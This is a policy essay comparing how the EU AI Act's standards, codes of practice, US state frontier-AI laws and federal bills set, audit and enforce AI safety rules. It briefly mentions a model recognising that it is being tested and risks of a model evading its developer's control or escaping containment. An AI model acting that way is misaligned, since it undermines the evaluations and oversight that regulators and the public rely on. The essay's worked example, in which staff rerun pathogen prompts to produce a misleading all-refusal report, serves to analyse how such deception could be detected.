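The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. On 22 May 2023, while the law was still in draft, it asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards on ten subjects by April 2025, including risk management, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards that Europe develops itself took 3.1 years to draft on average, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026), so the 23-month schedule allowed about 60% of the usual time for a much less familiar subject.

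In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about significant delays. By April 2025 they were saying that the standards would be ready in 2026, as reported by Kroet in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), dated 23 June, nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which the two organisations also missed. The decision gave them two months to update their work plan, so the plan was due about a week before the standards.

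In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on what they called exceptional measures to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could then skip the formal vote that normally follows.

These measures save time by giving most participants less influence. The working groups that would normally write the text receive the six drafts only "for information and final comments". When a draft skips the vote, the committee defers enquiry comments to the next edition. A national body could therefore point out a real flaw and still see the draft published with it, and that text could then gain a presumption of conformity. Choosing experts who are already active also favours people whose employers pay for their time.

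CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the package as temporary. It points out that anyone can still comment during the enquiry, and that the boards consulted the groups the EU funds to represent consumers, workers and others. This defence is reasonable for a standard on logging but less reassuring for one on bias, where participants may disagree about what the text should require and a later edition may come too late to help the people affected.

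EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, was the first standard to be finished. Its draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026). It seems to have gone through the formal approval vote, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records as closing on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by the end of July.

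The Commission has since cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, so a provider that follows the standard now has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and says the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026. Some accounts therefore give October as the publication date.

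The first standard took about 41 months to get from the request to that citation, slightly longer than the roughly 39 months the AI Act, which it supports, took from proposal to publication. The standard covers only one of the ten subjects. The rest were still under development on 21 October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can use the standard to organise its work, but it still has no cited standard for how accurate the software should be.

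### Why the standards were late

Standards committees usually write down methods that engineers already use. For parts of the AI Act, no such methods existed, as the newsletter adamleonsmith points out, so the committee had to develop them and agree on them at the same time. It also couldn't simply adopt international standards, because the Commission's request rules out any that don't fit the Act's purpose and definitions. The Commission had based its first request on a draft of the law and had to replace the request once the text was final.

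The committee's size also slowed it down. It has members from more than 20 countries, and *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation to national governments, said that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Some critics want more charities and small companies to take part. That may well produce a fairer standard, but it would also slow the work, because newcomers need time to learn the process and more disagreements come into the open.

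AI's novelty can't be the whole explanation, because Europe has also been slow with much older technologies. The revision of its cement standard has been under way for over a decade. Makers of internet-connected radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments. The Commission's evaluation found that harmonised standards across all subjects took an average of 6.1 years from request to citation, so 41 months is comparatively quick.

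Some of the 6.1 years pass after the experts finish. CEN-CENELEC's *Updated CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* reports an average of 1.2 years between publication and citation. The standards bodies accounted for 0.3 years of that, because they sent finished standards to the Commission in quarterly batches, and the Commission took the other 0.9. The standards bodies have stopped batching, and the Commission's share fell to 0.7 years in 2026. The wait for EN 18286 was only about three months, which suggests that officials can avoid much of the usual delay when they treat a standard as urgent.

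### The law moved instead

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, whether or not the standards were ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules. The European Parliament and the Council agreed, and amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

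| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The regulation's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists late standards as one cause of the delay, along with the lack of common specifications and other guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities to supervise the rules. The Commission and national governments were responsible for those other tasks, so on-time standards alone wouldn't have made the EU ready.

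*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't change that. People who want stricter rules have a different reason to dislike the delay, since a rejected job applicant now has to wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Both criticisms are fair, but the postponement shows that legislators can change a law quickly, since the amendment took less than eight months from proposal to signature.

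Changing a date is easy because nobody has to agree on a test, but the same regulation also contains a substantive new rule. Legislators banned the sale of AI systems intended to make fake nude pictures of real people, because applications that do this had spread since the EU adopted the AI Act. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such pictures and lack adequate safeguards. It took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation was signed and while most of the AI standards were still in draft.

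The legislators could move this quickly partly because they left the methods open. The preamble mentions several possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and filtering the system's output, and ties their adequacy to the state of the art. Developers can therefore adopt better filters without waiting for an amendment, but they also have to work out for themselves what counts as adequate, an uncertainty that standards are supposed to remove.

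Some high-risk systems may not have to comply even after the new deadlines. A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before its deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This rule makes sense for a lift with a ten-year production run, but it gives makers of hiring software a reason to launch early and to avoid improvements big enough to count as a significant change. The effect will depend on how strictly the authorities interpret "significant".

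### A code for general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission still hadn't requested harmonised standards for these models. If it sent a request now and the process took the recent average of 6.1 years, a standard would be cited in early 2033.

The Commission uses a code of practice as a stopgap. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The drafting took about nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025. It missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 but finished three weeks before the duties began. The later code on marking AI-generated content took about seven months.

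The codes were quicker partly because they carry less legal weight. A developer can rely on the general-purpose code to show that it meets the Act, and the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. But following the code doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the codes through a formal legal act, on the grounds that their legal effect was too limited to need one.

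Drafting the code quickly also left some questions to be settled later. Commitment 8 requires a company to assign internal responsibility for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The company must assign responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the Commission's publications office released a report devoted to interpreting this commitment.

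The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the wording, related law and purpose of the Code's commitment on allocating responsibility for risk, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers developers a checklist. A standards committee might have settled some of these questions before the Code was published, but developers would have had no agreed text for several years. In AI, having no text is probably worse than having an imperfect one.

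### The number in the American laws

California, New York and Illinois wrote the technical threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations, directly into their laws. California's bill was introduced in January 2025, signed that September and took effect in January 2026, so companies had binding duties within a year. Counting a similar bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the process took about two years, still much faster than the European standards.

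President Biden used the figure of 10²⁶ operations in an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report on their largest models, and California's legislators kept it after President Trump revoked the order. Developers have since found ways to get much better performance from the same amount of computing. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

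The laws may still cover Anthropic. In California, a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a transparency report before release applies only to frontier models, so the company could release a more capable model without a report if that model fell below the threshold. Many developers publish such reports voluntarily, but legislators passed these laws so that the public wouldn't have to depend on voluntary disclosure.

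Whether a model crosses the line can depend on what the law counts. Engineers often estimate the number of operations in the first stage of training as

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. If reinforcement learning then adds 10%, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶, just over it.

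Like Illinois's law, California's counts the computing used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run. It also counts reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so it would cover this model. But California's definition doesn't mention the computing used to train a larger model that the developer then distills into a smaller one, so the smaller model could be very capable and stay well below the threshold.

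Better training methods make any fixed computing threshold less useful. If they halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ by October 2026. A law that set its threshold at 10²⁶ to cover that level of ability would no longer do so. Cheaper chips also let more companies cross the threshold, including some whose models are unremarkable. The revenue test for the heaviest duties partly deals with this.

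California's officials can't correct the figure without a new law, though from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block, and can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its abilities justify it. The model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered in Europe even without reinforcement learning.

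Letting officials lower the American threshold would help for a while, but they would need good information to choose a new one. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders can't estimate a model's training compute well, regulators have to ask the company, and a company just below the threshold has little reason to volunteer the answer.

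A big advantage of a fixed number is that a developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will be covered, whereas a rule based on ability would depend on tests that nobody can run until the model exists. That predictability would be hard to give up entirely, so a low threshold combined with a power to add or exempt particular models seems better than a frozen number or no number at all.

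### Writing, revising and complying

| Text | Time to a first version | What a revision takes | When companies must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | 39 months | A vote by Parliament and the Council; under 8 months in 2026 | From December 2027 |
| EN 18286 | 41 months, including citation | A new draft, enquiry and citation | Never; it is one way to meet the Act |
| General-purpose code | About 9 months | Another round of drafting | Never; the duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |
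| California's frontier law | About 9 months | A new state law | Since January 2026 |

In these cases, the formal standard was the slowest to write. It may also be slow to revise, because a new edition doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. Citation takes 1.2 years on average, so if a committee updated a test in six months, the update would typically take more than another year to have legal effect.

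Industry protocols avoid this wait because they don't need official approval. For example, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol rebuilt part of it within two years of its launch. Its users mostly share the goal of getting software to connect. The IETF's working group on AI preferences also has no legal procedure to slow it down, but disagreement between publishers and AI companies has stalled it. An informal process is therefore likely to settle a file format quickly, but it may be no faster than a legislature at setting a limit on errors.

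The Commission hopes to speed up formal standards with the new standardisation law it proposed in October 2026. EUbusiness reports that the Commission expects to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and more use of specifications written elsewhere. Four years is still very long for AI. At that pace, a standard requested in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, would have been ready in October 2026.

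A more promising part of the proposal would let companies use interim documents as evidence of compliance while the full standard is unfinished. For AI, this could give companies guidance in the first year or two and help the committee learn which tests fail in practice. But it would give some legal weight to texts that fewer people have checked, so it would suit reporting formats and record-keeping better than limits on how often a system may wrongly reject someone.

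## How compliance is checked and breaches are punished

A rule changes what companies do only if somebody can discover a breach and punish it. Suppose a frontier developer tests whether its new model will help with a dangerous pathogen, and reports publicly that the model refused all 3,000 requests. The model had at first helped with 12 of them, but staff reran those prompts until it refused, and managers agreed to publish only the final runs. Every refusal in the report is real, but the report gives a false impression of how the model behaves. Whether anyone finds out depends mostly on who can inspect the underlying test records.

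### The EU's presumption in practice

For most high-risk AI systems in the EU, the company that makes the system is the first to check its compliance. A firm that makes software for screening job applicants, for example, has to compare its quality management and technical documentation with the AI Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration that the product conforms, attaches the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database, all without needing approval from an outside body.

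The rule for biometric systems, such as face recognition, is stricter and gives providers more reason to apply harmonised standards. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied the standards. Otherwise, even if the standards don't exist yet, they need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

National market surveillance authorities check products after they go on sale, and anyone can send them a complaint. They can demand the provider's technical documentation and its training and testing data. They can also demand the source code if other ways of checking have failed. If a system poses a risk and breaks the Act, they can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

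The presumption of conformity matters at this stage. If an authority doubts the screening firm's quality management but the firm says it follows EN 18286, the authority has to rebut the presumption. It can do so by showing that the firm didn't follow the standard in practice, for example because it wrote a procedure for handling complaints and never used it.

The authority can also rely on a requirement the standard doesn't cover. EN 18286 doesn't specify how accurate a screening tool must be, so following it won't protect the firm if the tool wrongly rejects a third of qualified women. If the standard itself is at fault, an authority can act before the Commission withdraws the citation, because the Act lets it order changes to a compliant system that still endangers people.

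A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving an authority misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. No authority has used these powers on a high-risk system yet, because the duties don't begin until December 2027.

The developer with the pathogen test would deal with the Commission instead, which supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The AI Office can request documents and test the model itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Act doesn't automatically treat a misleading public report as an offence. The developer would commit one by giving the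 AI Office the same figure in answer to a formal request, but the AI Office would still need some reason to ask about reruns.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. California and New York have no such requirement.

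The auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

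The law firm Morrison Foerster describes an audit of the requirements for the developer's safety framework, while Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley describe one that covers the whole Act. The difference matters for the pathogen report because a false transparency report breaches the Act, but the developer's framework may not mention reruns.

Even with a broad scope, the auditor could easily miss the problem, because all 3,000 transcripts behind the report are refusals. An auditor who can run the model has a better chance of finding it. If the model helps in 0.4% of independent attempts, 100 new attempts have a 33% chance of exposing at least one failure, and 500 have an 87% chance. One failure wouldn't prove that the developer lied, because 3,000 genuine refusals are compatible with a small failure rate. But it would give the auditor a reason to ask for the complete computer logs,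 which would show the reruns.

An employee may well be the first to reveal a problem. The Act bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on safety incidents and report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and these staff can use the attorney general's hotline as well.

If the attorney general learns about the reruns, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Nobody else can sue under the Act. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so the embarrassment would probably harm it more than the fine.

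Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers secret. This is normal legal advice, but a company that follows it too eagerly could discourage staff from writing down what auditors most need to know.

### Do generally accepted standards exist?

The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices. In American financial auditing, that phrase refers to a specific set of rules that require auditors to be independent, plan their work and gather enough evidence to support their opinion. Those principles also suit AI audits, but they don't specify how often to repeat a pathogen test or what to do if the model recognises the test.

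No equivalent set of rules exists for AI safety, although several groups have written parts of one. In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It covers matters such as auditors' competence, not the safety of a company's models. Accountants have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for checking non-financial claims such as a company's reported carbon emissions. It sets out how to run the engagement, but accountants must get suitable criteria elsewhere.

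The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 covers evaluators' independence. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, has proposed four levels of assurance. Higher levels require deeper access and more protection against deception. Of the four approaches, AVERI's proposal is the closest to what Illinois needs, but no profession has adopted it yet.

The auditors of 2028 will therefore have to choose much of their own method, and courts may later treat whatever most of them did as generally accepted. This isn't necessarily bad, since financial auditing also developed through practice. But the auditors will be paid by their clients, and a demanding method costs the client more.

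Auditors also check developers largely against text the developers wrote themselves. If a developer promises only to "evaluate models for significant biological risk", almost any test would satisfy that promise. If it promises to report every attempt, including reruns, a breach would be obvious. The Act therefore in effect gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to promise less. Illinois requires each framework to cover certain topics, which limits how much a company can leave out, but the company can still cover those topics vaguely.

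### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let federal officials set minimum requirements for frameworks and license some of the people who check them. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had released in June. The bill was still before Congress on 20 October, when *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's draft bill.

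The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates two levels of checking.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size over the past 36 months | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who checks | An independent auditor, without a licence | The same kind of auditor, plus a licensed independent verification organisation |
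| Main question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| How often | Every year | An audit every year and an assessment at least every six months |
| Limits on access | The company may restrict note-taking and copying | Restrictions must be narrowly tailored, and the report must describe any that matter |

The June draft was broader and would have required all large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The new bill's auditor for large developers closely resembles the one in Illinois, except that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", with no mention of "standards". This wording probably describes the field more accurately, but it gives a court even less to judge an auditor against.

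To get a licence, a verification organisation would submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the organisation's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the second case, the organisation could keep its licence if it had identified the flaw and the developer had ignored its advice.

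Unlike in Europe, private evaluators write the methods and an official approves them, with no standards committee in between. A verifier could replace a bad test much faster than CEN and CENELEC could revise a standard. But two verifiers could use different tests, making it harder for readers to compare their clients. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem through the minimum rules for assessments that the bill also requires.

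The bill's definition of adequate safety is harder to defend. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce benefits worth $200 billion, and the catastrophe it could cause would do $1 trillion of damage. The benefits outweigh the expected damage as long as the probability of the catastrophe is below 20%, so a model with a 19% chance of causing it could qualify, though few people would call that model safe. A verifier, which is a private company, could give large losses extra weight, but the bill leaves that choice to the verifier unless the Under Secretary's rules settle it.

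### The false report under the bill

The verifier of a very large developer could request the pathogen test's unredacted records and interview the staff who ran it. It would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix the problems, and the verifier would have seven more to say whether the plan was good enough. If the verifier discovered the reruns after it had approved the safeguards, and no longer stood by that approval, it would have seven days to file a new report.

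The bill forbids developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in a transparency report or conveying "a false impression". The second phrase fits the 12 reruns well, but the bill exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the managers could argue that everyone reruns prompts. That defence would be much weaker if a recognised standard required developers to report every attempt.

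The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If the report stayed uncorrected for 100 days, the total could reach $100 million. The developer would presumably argue that the violation ended the day it published the report.

The strongest sanction is for dangerous models rather than false statements. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order, without going to court first. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

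A mistaken order would also be expensive. A developer that earned all of its $10 billion annual revenue from one model could lose about $1.2 billion in 45 days. It could get a hearing within the department, but until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. This gives one political appointee a lot of power, although the short time limits and the required reports to Congress reduce the scope for abuse.

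### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers, but the evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the department couldn't set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

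Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says a model could be blocked only if there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The harm must also be above the same thresholds as in California's law.

To block the model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the court must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

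Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He compared this power with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and accepted that the bar for using it mustn't be so high that nobody ever does.

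Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court later. He also thinks the evaluator the developer chose may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. This second point seems especially strong, because a court that owes no deference to the evaluator could spend weeks on technical evidence that nobody else has been able to check.

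Both the FRONTIER Act and the June draft would override state rules on frontier developers' disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, but not child-safety laws. The FRONTIER Act's override has no expiry date, whereas DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft's would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. State attorneys general who opted in could still enforce the federal duties.

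Hashim expects either bill to override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The U.S. House bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", so a state might argue that duties it enacted earlier aren't new. If the bill passed before 2028 and that argument failed, Illinois would never receive its first audit report.

Anthropic's draft goes further by also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino has said the company will revise the wording to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. But it includes no licensing and no power to update the rules, so it relies heavily on the quality of evaluators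 that developers choose.

### When federal compliance satisfies state law

Congress could also create federal duties without overriding the states. All three state laws have clauses for this, which Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* compares. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own requirement. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal text. The state treats the developer as compliant as long as it follows that text, and failing to follow it is a breach of state law.

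California and New York accept federal equivalents only for incident reporting. Illinois also accepts them for developers' safety frameworks and for audits.

The June draft, for example, gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents. California allows the same, but New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline and could hardly treat 15 days as equivalent. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would probably satisfy all three states.

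Because these clauses refer to guidance, they can give legal force to federal documents that are normally voluntary, such as NIST's. If Illinois designated a federal guide to auditing frontier developers, a company that chose to follow the guide would break state law whenever it departed from it. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity but is stronger in one way. An EU authority can still show that a company broke the law despite following the standard, while under the American clauses all that matters is whether the company followed the federal text.

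None of this would help the developer with the pathogen test. According to Morrison Foerster, the clauses don't cover transparency reports, so it would still be up to the state to act on a false one.

### What happened to software ingredient lists

Governments can also demand information as customers. Their best-known attempt in software is the demand for a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. When researchers found a severe flaw in the widely used logging component Log4j in December 2021, a company with accurate lists could search them for affected products instead of inspecting each product.

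In May 2021 President Biden ordered work on purchasing rules, after Russian hackers got into federal networks through SolarWinds software. That July the Commerce Department published the minimum contents of a list of software components. They included seven data fields, such as the supplier and the component's name and version. Vendors could use existing formats such as SPDX and CycloneDX.

A 2022 memo from the White House budget office required vendors to attest that they developed software securely, but let each agency decide whether to also ask for a software bill of materials. Software companies still built tools to produce these lists, because few of them can ignore the federal government as a customer.

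The lists are often poor. In a study published in 2024, Sheng Yu and colleagues ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects and found that the tools often disagreed and missed components. A buyer who trusts a list that leaves out Log4j may be worse off than one who has no list and knows to check for it. The lists followed a standard format, but there was no standard method for finding components. The lack of a standard method is also the main weakness of the frontier developers' reports.

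In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the 2022 memo and told agencies to set their own requirements according to risk. Agencies can still ask for attestations and bills of materials, but no government-wide rule requires them to collect either. Purchasing rules spread the standard quickly, but an administration could drop them with a memo. Bills of materials have lasted better where legislators required them. Since 2023 an act of Congress has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a bill of materials, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require one for most digital products from December 2027.

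In December 2025, the budget office told agencies to ask vendors of large language models for documents such as model cards. The company behind the false pathogen report could then have to pay much more, because the False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from a company that deceives it to get paid. The Act also gives whistleblowers a share of the money.

In July 2025, for example, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold government agencies systems with security weaknesses while claiming its software met recognised standards. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems. A former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. A payment like that could persuade one of the staff who reran the prompts to come forward, but only if the developer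 sells to the government and the false report mattered to the sale.

### Insurers and courts

An insurer might ask the developer for its test results before covering it, and charge less if an independent auditor had confirmed them. If the developer lied, it could lose its cover when it needed to make a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, an electronics manufacturer, had wrongly said that it protected its servers with multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation.

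That is a strong reason to be honest, but it could leave victims worse off, since they would depend on the developer's own money. Insurance also works best for accidents that happen often enough to price, and there is no claims data on AI-assisted pandemics. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, so some developers may already lack cover.

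If someone used the model to hurt people, the victims could sue the developer. An American court would probably ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and 12 hidden failures would be damaging evidence. The victims would still have to show that the model made a real difference to the attack.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require injured people to prove negligence. A court must presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the company refused to hand over relevant evidence. A company that violates a safety rule can therefore be fined and also find it harder to defend itself in a lawsuit.

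But lawsuits over injuries start only after someone has been hurt. If no one misuses the model, the false report has no victims to bring such a case. And if the harm is large enough, the damages could exceed everything the company owns, and the threat of damages beyond that point adds little deterrence.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Most of these routes rely at some point on an auditor whom the developer picks and pays. Illinois and both federal proposals forbid payment that depends on the result. The ban stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

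Financial auditing has long had this problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors, banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board picks many risky audits to review, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct.

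Product certification has had serious failures too. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but PIP knew about the visits in advance. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test products or read business records, but had to act if it saw signs that a device might not comply. A frontier AI developer that knows when an auditor is coming can also tidy its records before the visit.

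The best evidence on remedies for inaccurate audits comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

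The researchers introduced the changes together, so it isn't clear which one mattered most. AI safety is also harder to check than smoke, since two auditors may reasonably disagree about whether an answer gives "significant" help. But a second auditor could repeat the pathogen test, and that risk would give the first auditor a good reason not to overlook the reruns.

The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. The bill also requires conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether verifiers are independent. But very large developers would still choose their own verifier. With perhaps five such developers and a few licensed verifiers, losing one client could cut a verifier's income by a third.

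Strict independence rules could also exclude useful evaluators. Transluce, for example, gets so much of its revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI that an official could reasonably conclude it isn't independent of the industry. The official might then struggle to find anyone else with the same skills.

The bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would accept work that could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But with this protection, a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence, so the government would have to be willing to revoke licences even when there are few replacements.

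Random assignment would address the main conflict of interest more directly. The Commerce Department could collect a fee from each very large developer, pay the verifiers from a common fund and assign them to developers at random. The bill already requires large developers to pay fees that cover the cost of registration, so this would be a modest extension. A developer could keep the right to reject a verifier with a real conflict, such as one that also advises a competitor, but it could no longer replace one for asking to see the logs.
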